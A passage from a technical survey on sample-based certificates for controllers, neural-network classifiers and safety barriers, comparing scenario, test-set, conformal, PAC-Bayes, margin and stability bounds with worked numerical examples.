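| A state and a disturbance | Slack in a safety inequality | A state and disturbance that break the inequality |
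| States of a noisy system | Level that a safety certificate reaches on the unsafe region | A state where the certificate's inequalities fail |
| Models of a plant | Controller's stability margin minus the largest distance from the nominal model | A model that is farther away |
| Labelled inputs, each with all permitted changes | Smallest lead over all those changes | An input with at least one harmful change |

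### Random noise on one image

An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. To test it on one image, engineers can change every pixel by a random amount of at most 0.1 and record how far the correct class's score is above or below the highest of the others. If the correct class is ahead in all of 1000 noisy copies, they can claim with confidence 1 − β, where β = 10^-6, that at most 1.4% of noise patterns lead to a wrong answer.

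In 2022 Li, Yang and colleagues published a more demanding test, DeepPAC, in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the learning theorists' name for guarantees with an ε and a β. For each rival class, DeepPAC fits an affine function (a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant) to the correct class's lead over that rival. It chooses the weights that minimize λ, the largest error over the sampled noise. A violation is a noise pattern for which the error exceeds λ.

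The affine function's minimum over all permitted changes is easy to compute exactly by moving each pixel as far as possible in the direction that lowers the function. If this minimum is greater than λ, the correct class still scores higher than that rival class for all permitted changes except a set of probability at most ε.

The fit is a convex scenario program, and the number of noisy copies it needs grows with the number of pixels. An image of 784 pixels needs 784 weights, a constant and λ, or 786 variables. The explicit sample-size formula derived from the binomial sum then requires about 160,000 noisy copies for ε = 1% and β = 10^-6. Li and colleagues reduce the number of variables by concentrating on the pixels that influence the score most. Engineers can also fit the weights on one batch of noise and compute only λ on a fresh batch. The second step has a single variable, so 1,375 copies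 are enough for it, whatever the size of the network.

### Environments known only through trajectories

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) certifies policies, rules for choosing an action in each state. The environments are Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. In one example, a drone flies past obstacles to a target, and the wind determines the transition probabilities. Each observation is an environment, such as one day's wind. In this example, a policy's performance in an environment is the probability that the drone reaches the target without hitting an obstacle.

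The team trains a policy on 300 environments and certifies it on another 300. The certified value is the policy's lowest performance in the second group, which is also the solution to the program that maximizes γ with the policy held fixed. A violation is a new environment in which the policy performs below that value.

Earlier methods assumed that the engineers know each sampled environment completely. Here they have only recorded trajectories, up to a million per environment. They use these to compute an interval for every transition probability, then calculate the policy's performance under the worst probabilities in those intervals. For each environment, this gives a lower bound on the true performance, and the bound is wrong with probability at most 10^-4.

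If the guarantee required all 300 lower bounds to hold, it could fail with a probability of 3% from this source alone, but the team wants a total of β = 1%. They therefore allow a few bounds to be wrong. If at most one is too high, the smallest of the 300 can't exceed the second-lowest true performance. The team then only needs to limit the probability of a performance below the second-lowest, using the binomial sum for one discarded observation.

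Two or more lower bounds are wrong with probability 0.04%, which leaves 0.96% for the binomial sum. Solving for ε gives 2.2%, compared with 1.5% for fully known environments. Schnitzer and colleagues report a slightly weaker bound of 2.7%. At β = 10^-6, the same calculation gives 6.9%, compared with 4.5% for fully known environments.

For the drone, the certified performance was 0.710, and the true performance in the worst of the sampled environments was 0.711. The policy performed below the certified value in 0.3% of 1000 new environments. Discarding the five worst sampled environments raised the bound on the risk to 5.2% and the observed risk to 2.3%. Discarding ten raised them to 7.5% and 5.7%.

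Two details affect how strictly the guarantee holds. Schnitzer and colleagues report results for the best-performing of several policies. If they used the certification environments to choose that policy, the guarantee would require dividing β among the candidates. The intervals also rely on a normal approximation that can fail for rare transitions. Suppose the nominal error probability is one in a billion and a transition occurs 0.006 times in the data on average. It will occur once in about 0.6% of datasets, and the interval will then lie entirely above the transition's true probability. Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem, although such rare transitions probably have little effect on the certified performance.

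### States of a system that has to stay safe

Bai Xue, one of DeepPAC's developers, used a similar program with five colleagues in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. They know neither the system's equations nor the distribution of its disturbances. They draw a state uniformly from the set of safe states, let the system take one step and record where it ends up.

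The certificate is a barrier function h, nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it. If the current state is safe and h(next state) ≥ c·h(current state) for a fixed c between 0 and 1, the next state is also safe. The program chooses the coefficients of h to minimize ξ, the amount by which the sampled transitions fall short of this inequality. Engineers accept the certificate if the minimum is zero. A violation is a state and disturbance for which the inequality fails.

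The program's five variables are four coefficients and ξ. The team wants at least 95% of safe states to have at least a 95% chance of remaining safe at the next step. It is enough to bound the joint probability of violation by 0.25%, because if more than 5% of states failed with probability above 5%, the joint probability would exceed 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. For ε = 0.25% and β = 10^-6, the explicit formula requires 15,053 transitions. The exact binomial sum would require about 9,400, and a bound based on VC dimension about 127,000. The VC bound also covers barrier functions that are not linear in their coefficients, including some neural networks.

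Engineers with a simulator can try several disturbances from each state. With 1000 states and one disturbance each, the guarantee is that at least 80% of states each stay safe with probability at least 80%. With ten disturbances per state, the authors report that this safety probability rises to 96%, and an exact calculation gives 98%. A state that fails more than 2.1% of the time would fail at least one of ten trials with probability above 19%, and too many such states would contradict the bound on the joint probability. But 10,000 separate states with one disturbance each would also give 98%, so repeating states mainly helps when new ones are hard to sample.

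In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) look for certificates that limit the probability of an accident over a whole journey, which the one-step guarantee doesn't do directly. Their systems move continuously under random noise and should reach a goal before entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a neural network whose output is nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 at the possible starting states, and at least b in the unsafe region. Outside the goal and the unsafe region, its expected output must fall as the system moves. If these inequalities hold at every state, the system reaches the goal first with probability at least 1 − 1/b.

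The team trains the network in the usual way, then freezes everything except its last layer. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so each sampled state adds only linear constraints, and a linear program can find the weights that maximize b. Without this adjustment, the pretrained network violated at least one sampled constraint in every case they tried.

For a ten-dimensional system with N = 100,000 sampled states and β = 10^-9, the program ran in under ten seconds and gave ε = 0.13%. The value of b corresponded to a success probability of 99.994%. Increasing N to a million reduced ε to 0.013%. The team's other method divides the state space into cells and checks the inequalities on each whole cell, so no violating set remains. In five dimensions, it needed 342,208 cells and almost 32 hours, and the team did not try it in higher dimensions.

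The figures 0.13% and 99.994% don't together guarantee safety because, as Kong and colleagues point out, the success probability holds only if the inequalities also hold inside the violating set. A system that passes through this set on its way to the goal may enter the unsafe region far more often than expected from the certificate.

### Models of a plant and the gap metric

Control engineers often design a controller for one nominal model and hope that it also works on the real plant. The *gap metric* is a distance between 0 and 1 that compares the input and output signals of two linear systems. A controller stabilizes every plant whose gap from the nominal model is smaller than the controller's stability margin on that model. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (Renganathan, 2025) treats the plant as random, which makes its gap from the nominal model random too.

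In Renganathan's example, the nominal plant is 1/(s + 1) and the real one is 1/(s + 1 + θ), where θ is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.25. The controller (s + 2)/(2(s + 3)) has a stability margin of 0.8944. For ε = 5% and β = 1%, the formula for a fixed decision requires 90 sampled plants. Renganathan draws 10,000 and finds a largest gap of 0.7019, which is below the stability margin, so the controller stabilizes at least 95% of plants with 99% confidence. With 10,000 samples, the same formula gives tighter bounds of ε = 0.05% at β = 1% and ε = 0.14% at β = 10^-6.

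When Renganathan doubles the standard deviation, some of the sampled plants are unstable and the largest gap rises to 1. The bound on the probability of a larger gap still holds, but it no longer implies stability because 1 exceeds the margin. The controller still stabilizes every plant with θ above −4/3, which is 99.6% of them. Engineers who tested stability directly would find about 38 failures among the 10,000 plants and could claim a failure probability of about 0.55% at β = 1%. The gap certificate gives no bound on the failure probability here because it depends on the worst sampled plant and on a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for stability.

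### Rare under random sampling, easy to find

These certificates limit the probability that a random draw lands in the violating set, but an adversary doesn't draw at random. Consider a classifier whose lead for the correct class is a sum of 784 pixels, each weighted 1 or −1, and noise that changes each pixel independently by up to 0.1. The changes mostly cancel, so the lead shifts with a standard deviation of only 1.6. If the lead is 9.7, or six standard deviations, about one noise pattern in a billion produces a wrong answer, and a sample of a million patterns would almost certainly contain none.

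An adversary who knows the signs of the weights can make all the changes push in the same direction, and then changing each pixel by 0.0124, about an eighth of the permitted amount, removes the lead. Search methods can look for such a change by following the network's gradient, so a small violating set isn't much harder to find. DeepPAC would detect this attack, because its affine function would fit the lead exactly and fall below zero within the permitted changes. But for a real network, the harmful change may lie in the small set where the fit is wrong.

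The work on one-step safety contains a similar case. The safe set is a disk of radius 0.8 around the origin, and the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1 but can reach −0.7. From the state (0.8, 0), a disturbance of −0.7 moves the first coordinate to 0.8016, outside the disk. In a simulation of a million states with a thousand successors each, no successor left the disk. The certificate is reasonable for ordinary disturbances, but someone who could choose the disturbance could push the system out.

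### Compression with worst-case changes

A sampled certificate can cover an adversary if the requirement accounts for every change the adversary may make. Engineers draw images at random, and an image passes only if the classifier is right under every permitted change to it. V is then the probability that the classifier is wrong on a new image under at least one permitted change. The images are still drawn at random, so the 1986 compression proof applies unchanged. The remaining question is whether a learner can meet this requirement with a small compression set.

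Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that a robust classifier can be learned from samples whenever the classifiers come from a family of finite VC dimension and one of them meets the robustness requirement. The usual VC argument doesn't prove this, because even in a family of VC dimension 1, the sets of images that have a harmful change can have infinite VC dimension.

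1. Take every small subset of the training images, with a size proportional to the VC dimension. For each subset, choose a classifier from the family that is right under all permitted changes to those images. This gives a finite list of classifiers.
2. Each image has infinitely many permitted changes, but the classifiers on the list can only be right or wrong on each one. Group together the changed images on which the same classifiers are wrong, and keep one representative from each group.
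3. Give the representatives weights. By ordinary learning theory, some classifier on the list is right on at least two thirds of the total weight. Select it, raise the relative weight of the representatives that it gets wrong, and repeat. After enough rounds, a majority vote of the selected classifiers is right on every representative, and so on every permitted change to every training image.
4. A random selection of these classifiers can replace the full vote. The number needed depends on the family but not on the number of images.
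5. Each remaining classifier comes from a small subset of the training images, so all these subsets together form a compression set for the vote.

Montasser and colleagues count ordered sequences of retained images instead of subsets. With N = 1000, β = 10^-6 and ten retained images, their bound gives 8.4%, compared with 6.6% for the 1986 formula. In practice the compression set would be much larger than ten images, because its size is roughly the VC dimension times the *dual VC dimension*, which is the largest number of classifiers for which inputs can produce every pattern of answers. For a VC dimension of 10, the dual can be as high as 2,047, so the product can exceed 20,000 before constant factors are included.

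The final classifier is a majority vote, which may not belong to the original family. This is what "improperly" means in the title. Montasser and colleagues construct a family of VC dimension 1 for which no learner restricted to the family can succeed.

Showing that a classifier passes an image in this sense requires a proof that it is right under every permitted change. Testing a thousand random changes isn't enough, because it brings back the earlier problem. For large neural networks, the proof is often the hardest part. The compression argument then extends the proven result from the training images to new ones.

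### From violating mass to the worst case

To turn a small violation probability into a limit on the worst case, engineers need to know something about how the margin varies between the sampled conditions. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) survey three groups of guarantees for dynamical systems: PAC and scenario bounds, those based on Lipschitz conditions, and those based on structure such as monotonicity. Monotonicity is the most convenient when it holds. For example, if less friction always reduces the margin, engineers can find the worst case by testing the slipperiest road.

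A *Lipschitz condition* is a limit L on how fast the margin can change. Suppose the engineers rescale each of n conditions to run from 0 to 1, draw points uniformly from the resulting cube, and measure the distance between two points as the largest difference in any coordinate. The limit on the worst case then follows in three steps.

1. Take the point with the worst margin, and all points of the cube within distance r of it. Even if the worst point is in a corner, these points make up at least r^n of the volume.
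2. The violating set has probability at most ε. If r is greater than ε^(1/n), it can't contain all of those points, so at least one has a margin no lower than the estimated robustness value.
3. The margin changes by at most L·r between that point and the worst one. Letting r shrink to ε^(1/n) gives

worst-case margin ≥ estimated robustness value − L·ε^(1/n).

For ε = 0.01, a good point lies within 0.01 of the worst one if there is one condition, but the distance may be 0.63 if there are ten. The last two columns show the values required to reduce this distance to 0.1 for a fixed decision at β = 10^-6.

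| Conditions n | Distance for ε = 1% | ε needed for a distance of 0.1 | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 132 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1% | 1,375 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 10^-6 | 13.8 million |
| 10 | 0.63 | 10^-10 | 138 billion |

Suppose the fixed braking controller's smallest margin over a thousand roads was 0.8 metres, and the margin can change by at most 20 metres across the full range of a condition. If only friction varies, ε = 1.37% guarantees a worst-case margin of at least 0.53 metres, so the car never collides. If slope varies as well, the guaranteed margin falls to −1.5 metres. If all six of the car's conditions vary, it falls to −9 metres, which no longer rules out a serious collision.

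The number of dimensions does not affect ε, which makes sampling attractive for large systems, but in higher dimensions a violating set with the same share of the volume can extend much further across the region. In the ten-dimensional example of Kong and colleagues, a violating set with 0.13% of the volume could be a cube about half as wide as the whole region in every direction. They also note that the number of samples required by some earlier sampling methods grows exponentially with the dimension. Methods that aim for a guarantee at every state by using a Lipschitz constant face the growth shown in the table.

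L also has to come from knowledge of the system. If the engineers estimate it from the steepest change in their sample, they may miss a steeper one between the sampled points. A patch of black ice can make the margin drop so abruptly that no useful L exists. If the conditions aren't uniformly distributed, the engineers also need a lower bound on their probability density. If that bound is a tenth of the uniform density, 10ε replaces ε in the formula.

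### When future conditions follow another distribution

If the probability of every event changes by at most ρ between the sampled distribution and the future one, the new violation probability is at most ε + ρ. Suppose the engineers sampled only summer roads, but 5% of future roads will be winter roads and the controller fails on all of them. The bound for a fixed controller then rises from 1.4% to 0.95 × 1.4% + 5% = 6.3%.

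The limit is tighter when the same conditions occur in different proportions. If none becomes more than c times as frequent, V is at most cε. When wet roads become twice as common and no other condition increases more than that, the bound rises from 1.4% to 2.7%. If the engineers know the ratio of new to old frequency for each condition, they can also adjust the sample by keeping each observation with a probability proportional to its ratio. The observations they keep are independent draws from the new distribution. With c = 2, about 500 of the thousand remain. The bound for a fixed controller is again 2.7%, but the engineers can now also retrain the controller for the new conditions.

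Neither method works if conditions drift to values that never occurred before, for example if every road becomes slightly slipperier as the tyres age. A Lipschitz condition on the margin helps in this case. If friction falls by at most 0.02 of its range, and the margin changes at a rate of at most 20 metres per full range of friction, then the margin shrinks by at most 0.4 metres. The engineers can therefore lower the reported value from 0.8 to 0.4 metres and keep the same ε.

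Xue and his colleagues draw states uniformly for the one-step safety certificate, but the distribution changes as soon as the system starts moving. They argue that the uniform distribution only serves to measure the size of the safe region, since whether a state is safe doesn't depend on how often the system visits it. But the probability of an accident does depend on how often the system visits each state. If the system spends its time evenly in one tenth of the safe set, c is 10, and the 5% of states without a guarantee could make up half of the states it visits. Engineers who can record the running system should sample from the states it reaches, and sample again whenever a new controller changes those states.

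### Dependent observations

In the compression proof, a decision is built from a chosen subset of the observations and tested on the rest. If neighbouring observations are almost identical, as in a log that records the road every second, many of these tests nearly repeat the data used to build the decision.

One remedy is to keep only observations that are far enough apart. If the engineers keep every tenth observation out of 1,000, 100 remain, and ε for a fixed controller is 12.9%, the same as for the log that repeated every condition ten times. For a controller trained by a preferent rule that retains ten observations, ε rises from 3.8% to 34%.

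The remaining observations don't have to be fully independent. Suppose that treating each one as independent of all the earlier ones changes the probability of any event by at most b. For 100 observations, the total change is at most 99b, which the engineers add to the confidence parameter β. With b = 10^-8, β rises from one in a million to about two in a million. A thousand observations are too few to establish such a small b, so the engineers have to justify it by how they collected the data, for instance on separate trips on different days.

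Dependence can also enter through the proof. Xue and his colleagues correct a 2020 theorem by Xue, Zhang and others about continuous-time systems. The earlier proof applied the scenario approach first to the starting states and then to the times, but used the same sampled times in both steps. The second step therefore tested a result that those times had already influenced. The new proof uses Markov's inequality and disturbances independent of the original sample.

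### Several requirements at once

A braking controller may have to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and keep the passengers comfortable. If it meets all these requirements on every observation, engineers can combine them into one by taking the smallest margin. With ten retained observations and a preferent rule, the probability that the controller fails at least one requirement on a new road is at most 3.8%. The same limit applies to each requirement separately, so there is no need to divide β among them.

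When some requirements fail in the sample, a single claim covering all requirements gives a looser bound than necessary for the others. Suppose the controller avoids every collision but brakes uncomfortably hard on 20 roads outside the compression set. Including these roads in a combined claim gives k = 30 and a bound of 7.0% on the probability of either kind of failure. The engineers can instead make two claims, each with half of β, which bound the probability of a collision by 3.9%, using k = 10, and the probability of uncomfortable braking by 7.1%, using k = 30. Both claims hold together with probability at least 1 − 10^-6.

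Dividing β is easy to forget when a method makes its estimates in stages. Xue and colleagues criticize a 2025 method for controlling nonlinear systems because it uses the same β at several stages, so the probability that at least one stage fails could be larger than β. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the error probability equally among the unknown transitions in an environment. If all 86,912 transitions in the drone model were unknown, each interval would have an error probability of about one in a billion and would be a little over one and a half times as wide as it would be if only one transition were unknown.

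The increase is also modest for failure rates. With ten retained observations, certifying a thousand separate requirements bounds the failure rate of each at 4.7%, the same bound as for choosing among all the decisions of a Pick-to-Learn run. The probability that a new road leads to a violation of at least one requirement could be far higher, up to the sum of the individual probabilities, so engineers who care about any failure still need the combined claim.

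## Comparison with test sets, conformal prediction, PAC-Bayes and margin bounds (1998–2026)

Compression bounds let engineers train on all their data, but they only help if a small part of the data determines the result. Testing on held-out observations requires no knowledge of the learner. Other methods rely on a margin in the constraints, a prior distribution over decisions, or a learner whose result depends little on any single observation.

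### Test sets

Suppose the engineers train a controller on 500 of their thousand observations, freeze it, and find that it fails on s of the other m = 500. Their bound ε is the solution of

Σ C(m,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(m−i) = β, summed over i from 0 to s.

The left-hand side is the probability that a controller with violation probability ε fails at most s times. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound, and for s = 0 it is the formula for a decision fixed before sampling. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) point out that no bound computed from the number of failures can be tighter. For m = 500 and β = 10^-6, ε is 2.7% with no failures, 5.0% with five and 6.7% with ten.

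A test without failures therefore gives a lower figure, 2.73%, than the 3.8% for a preferent rule that retains ten of a thousand observations. The preferent rule gives the lower figure only if it retains four observations or fewer, because its bound is 2.68% at four and 2.89% at five. The engineers could also hold back only 353 observations for testing. With no failures, they would match the 3.8% and still have 647 observations for training.

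However, a controller trained on fewer observations is usually worse and may not pass every test. In a fully supported convex program with ten variables, the average V is 2.0% after 500 observations and 1.0% after a thousand. If 500 observations are used for the design and 500 for testing, about ten of the test roads will give a margin below the reported minimum, and the test-set bound is 6.7%. If all thousand are used for the design, the binomial bound is 3.2%. A test set gives a tighter bound when the true V is far below the worst case covered by the binomial bound.

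The certificate applies only to the frozen controller. If the engineers retrain on all thousand observations after the test, the new controller is probably better, but the certificate doesn't cover it. If they use the test results to choose among several candidates, they have to divide β among the candidates.

Holding back data for testing is a drawback when data are scarce. Rocchetta and colleagues note that cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, can perform poorly on small or very unbalanced datasets. They trained support vector machines on 13 real problems and compared bounds that need no test data. When the classifier could separate the data, the scenario bounds were often the tightest and always below 100%.

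### Adding test results to a complexity bound

Engineers can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose they design a controller by a convex program with ten variables on 500 observations and then test it on another 500. A false certificate requires two things to happen. The design must have V > ε, which has at most the probability given by the binomial sum, and it must then pass all the tests, which has probability below (1 − ε)^500. The probability of both is at most

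(1 − ε)^500 · Σ C(500,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(500−i), summed over i from 0 to 9.

Setting this equal to 10^-6 gives ε = 2.4%, compared with 2.7% for the tests alone. The calculation assigns all of β to the case where no test fails, so engineers who also want a claim after one or two failures have to divide β among those cases.

*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* develops bounds that use both the observed number of support constraints and the validation results, because validation alone takes a very large number of samples to establish a low risk. These bounds include many earlier ones as special cases. The case studies are about designing controllers for the sideways motion of an aircraft.

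### Conformal prediction as a program with one variable

If some test roads give margins below the reported minimum, the engineers can lower the reported value to the smallest test margin. All 500 roads then pass, and because the engineers changed only one number in response to the test data, the bound is 2.7% whatever the original value was.

*Conformal prediction* applies this idea to any model. It requires a trained model and a score that measures how poorly the model fits an observation, such as the size of the prediction error. The engineers compute the score on n calibration observations not used for training and set a threshold q at one of the largest scores. For a new input, the prediction set contains every outcome with a score of at most q. The *coverage* is the probability that this set contains the true outcome, so V is 1 minus the coverage.

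We can work out exactly how the coverage varies with the calibration data when the scores have a continuous distribution and the threshold is the calibration score with l others above it.

1. Replace each score by the probability that a new score exceeds it. These n probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the case of a frozen controller.
2. The largest score has the smallest of these probabilities. V is the probability that belongs to the threshold, so it is the (l + 1)-th smallest of n uniform numbers. Statisticians call this the Beta(l + 1, n − l) distribution.
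3. V exceeds ε exactly when at most l of the n numbers fall below ε. The probability of this is Σ C(n,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to l.

The result is the Clopper–Pearson formula with l failures. It is also the scenario bound for the one-variable program that minimizes q subject to score(z_i) ≤ q and discards l observations. The formulas match because the 2011 bound for discarded observations has no extra factor when there is only one variable. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes conformal prediction as this program and also treats interval models with more parameters as scenario programs.

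Conformal guarantees usually concern the average of V over all possible calibration sets, which is (l + 1)/(n + 1). For n = 500 and l = 4, this is 1.0%, and users describe the prediction set as having 99% coverage. But V exceeds 1% for about 44% of calibration sets. To bound V for their own calibration set at β = 10^-6, the engineers must use the formula in step 3, which gives 4.6%. The guarantee on the average assumes less about the data. It holds whenever all orderings of the observations are equally likely, even if the observations are not independent. Deglurkar and colleagues needed a guarantee for a given calibration set, so they used the Beta distribution to choose the set's size.

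Engineers can enlarge the prediction set after calibration. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* proves that the bound for a certified region also holds for any region that contains it. If the calibrated margin is 0.53 metres, they can report 0.5 metres and keep the same ε.

Conformal prediction can also reproduce known scenario bounds for programs with many variables. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) do this in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* by choosing suitable scores and prediction sets. In the other direction, they treat the ranking of scores as a one-variable program with discarded constraints and recover the standard conformal guarantee. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) identifies one of the recovered results as the average violation of a fully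 supported program, d/(N + 1). Both theories rely on the same symmetry, that each of N + 1 observations is equally likely to be the new one. The 2026 work also states that, despite the connection, Garatti and Campi's result still applies, so no useful guarantee conditional on a particular observed k holds for every distribution.

### PAC-Bayes and the price of a subset

McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998. The engineers choose a prior distribution P over decisions before they see the data. After training they choose a second distribution Q and draw a decision from it each time they need one. With probability at least 1 − β, the following holds for every Q at once:

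average V under Q ≤ average observed failure rate under Q + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/β)]/(2N)).

KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of ln(Q(x)/P(x)), where x is a decision. It measures how far the engineers' choice of Q is from the prior P. If Q puts all its weight on one decision, KL is ln(1/P(x)), the same term as in a union bound that gives each decision the share P(x) of β. If Q is spread evenly over a thousand decisions with that same prior probability, KL is lower by ln 1000 ≈ 6.9.

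Because the decisions depend on the data, the engineers recover the compression bound by spreading the prior over sets of positions in the sample. Every set of ten positions among a thousand gets probability 1/C(1000,10). A Q that selects one set then has KL = ln C(1000,10) = 53.9, the same term as in the 1986 bound. As in that bound, only the other 990 observations serve as a test, so 990 replaces N in the formula.

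With no failures, the square-root formula gives a bound of 19.1%. The sharper version, which has the same left-hand side as the 2025 bound for average losses, gives 7.0%. The 1986 subset bound gives 6.6%, which is lower because it lacks the term ln(2√990) = 4.1. If a thousand different subsets all produced decisions without failures, drawing one at random each time would lower the 7.0% to 6.4%. PAC-Bayes does not use preference, so it does not reach 3.8%.

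For neural networks, P is usually a bell-shaped distribution of the weights around a pretrained network. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained one network on 20% of the MNIST training digits and another on 60–70% of the CIFAR10 training images, which are small photographs, then trained the distributions on the remaining data. KL was only 4.7 and 1.6, so this later training hardly changed the networks. At 99% confidence, the bounds on the average error were 2.3% for the digits and 14.0% for the photographs, compared with errors of 0.8% and 11.3% on new images. These certificates work much like a test set, since almost all the learning uses one part of the data and the rest serves as a check.

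### Bounds that depend on the margin instead of the dimension

In *Margin-based scenario approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, Lauer (2024) requires the designer to satisfy the sampled constraints by a margin γ. For the braking controller, the engineers would fix γ = 0.5 metres in advance and look for parameters that keep a margin of at least 0.5 metres on every sampled road. A violation now means a collision, so V is the probability that the margin is negative on a new road.

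The proof gives each road a penalty of 1 if the car collides, 0 if it has at least γ to spare, and a proportional value in between. The average penalty over all possible roads is at least V. With probability at least 1 − β, every decision in the search region satisfies

V ≤ average penalty in the sample + (2/γ)·R + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

R is the *Rademacher complexity* of the family of decisions, which measures how well the family can fit random noise. Each observation gets a random sign, and R is the largest signed average of the margins that any decision in the family achieves, averaged over all signs and samples.

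In the simplest case, the margin is the scalar product of a vector φ that depends on the decision and a vector ψ that depends on the observation, plus a term that doesn't depend on the decision. Let Λ be the largest possible length of φ and τ the largest possible length of ψ. When the N observation vectors are given random signs, they partly cancel, and their sum has an average length of at most τ√N. The signed average of the margins can't exceed Λ times this length divided by N, so R ≤ τΛ/√N, which doesn't explicitly depend on the number of coordinates.

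The drawback is that Lauer's bound improves more slowly with N. In the running case, its last term alone is 8.3%. If τΛ/γ is 2, Lauer's illustrative value, the bound is 21.0%, about the same as the binomial bound for a convex program with 150 variables. For ε = 1% at β = 10^-6, Lauer's formula requires about 439,000 observations, regardless of the number of variables. The explicit formula for convex programs requires more only above roughly 2,180 variables.

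Lauer tested the method on a convex problem with 500 variables, using β = 1%, γ = 0.5 and a search region of radius 1. His comparison uses the explicit formula for convex programs. The table also includes the exact binomial sum, which is considerably lower.

| Observations N | Explicit convex formula | Binomial sum | Margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 100% | 53.6% | 17.4% |
| 3,000 | 33.6% | 18.3% | 10.1% |
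| 20,000 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The margin bound is clearly better for small samples, but the binomial sum is better by 20,000 observations. With 1,000 observations, the ordinary solution violated 44.7% of new constraints, while the solution with a margin violated almost none and had a 2.6% worse objective. When Lauer restricted each variable to ten values, which makes the problem nonconvex, the margin bound stayed the same, but the known bound for such problems rose to 77.1% at N = 3,000.

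Because the bound covers every decision in the region, the engineers don't need to find the optimum, and they can allow some sampled roads to fall short of γ. But they need to know τ and Λ, which can both depend on the dimension. If a decision has d parameters that each range from −1 to 1, and φ is the vector of parameters, then Λ is √d. A good preliminary guess can reduce Λ, since Λ can be measured from the centre of a smaller search region. If the engineers want to choose γ after seeing the data, the bound needs a small extra term. Lauer's result covers polynomials in the decision's parameters and combinations of them by sums, minima and maxima. Deep networks generally don't have this form.

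### Certified stability of the training procedure

Learning theorists also call a training procedure stable if small changes in the data have small effects. If replacing one training observation changes the loss on any observation by at most s, then the expected loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most s on average. Proven upper bounds on s for neural networks are usually too large to be useful.

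Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute such limits with formal verification.

1. They follow training step by step and keep an interval for every weight. The intervals contain the weights that training would have produced from any dataset with at most j replaced observations.
2. They pass an observation through the network with intervals in place of weights, which gives an interval for its loss. The width of this interval limits the effect of the replacements.
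3. The average gap depends on all the datasets the engineers might have drawn, so a limit for the observed dataset is not enough. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore take the largest stability value over all datasets after multiplying each by e^(−bj), where j is the number of observations that differ from the real data. Call the result B. Replacing one observation changes ln B by at most b, so B rarely falls far below its average.
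4. With probability at least 1 − β, the average gap is at most B · exp(b√(N ln(1/β)/2) + Nb²/8).

With b = 1/√N, the exponential factor is 3.9 at β = 5%, the β used in their experiments, and 15.7 at β = 10^-6. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, but it requires the intervals to be finite, which the verification itself checks.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested small networks on artificial data, on MNIST, and on top of a frozen image network and frozen language models. Most of the trained parts had a hidden layer of 16 nodes and were trained on 500 observations. For a network trained in 100 steps, computing the bounds for a hundred values of j took 2.0 to 3.5 seconds. They report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones. A numerical approximation from earlier work often fell below the true gap, so it wasn't a valid bound. Elmecker-Plakolm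 and Wicker's bounds loosen as networks get deeper, because the intervals widen at every layer.

The guarantee concerns the average gap over training sets, not the network the engineers have trained. A second bound covers that network, but it multiplies the largest loss change by 1 + √(2N ln(1/β)), which is 167 in the running case. The loss change must also cover replacement of the whole dataset, and if this could change the loss by 0.6% of its range, the bound would be useless. For the average gap, the main experiments also use 500 or 1,000 labelled observations outside the training set, which engineers could use as an ordinary test set for the finished network.

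### Certifying one network through another

Bazinet and colleagues leave the original network alone and certify a simpler surrogate. If the original network is wrong on an input, then either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree. By the union bound,

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree.

A compression, PAC-Bayes or test-set bound limits the surrogate's error. The engineers estimate the probability of disagreement on separate inputs and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. These inputs don't need labels, which are often the hardest part of the data to obtain.

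The table gives the resulting bounds on the original network's error at 99% confidence. "Description length" means that the surrogate's adjustments fit into a few dozen bytes, so a union bound over all such descriptions does not loosen the result too much.

| How the surrogate gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Description length | 3.5% | 35.1% |
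| Pick-to-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| *Original network's error on test images* | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The best method that Bazinet and colleagues found for certifying the unmodified networks directly gave error bounds of 86.6% and 90.6%, about the error of random guessing. The surrogate bounds are much better, but on the photographs they are still at least three times the measured error. A surrogate that makes many more mistakes than the original has to disagree with it often, so those mistakes raise the bound twice, once as errors and once as disagreements.

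In both columns, the bound for the best surrogate comes from a test set. If the roughly 10,000 images used to measure disagreement had labels, the engineers could test the original network on them instead. At the measured error rates, this would give a bound of about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.5% for CIFAR10. The method is therefore most useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are scarce.

The disagreement bound is also useful without any surrogate guarantee when engineers replace a network with a compressed copy. Bazinet and colleagues compressed two language models that classify product reviews to 4 bits per weight, and could guarantee that the error rate rose by no more than about two percentage points.

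### Assumptions, data and guarantees

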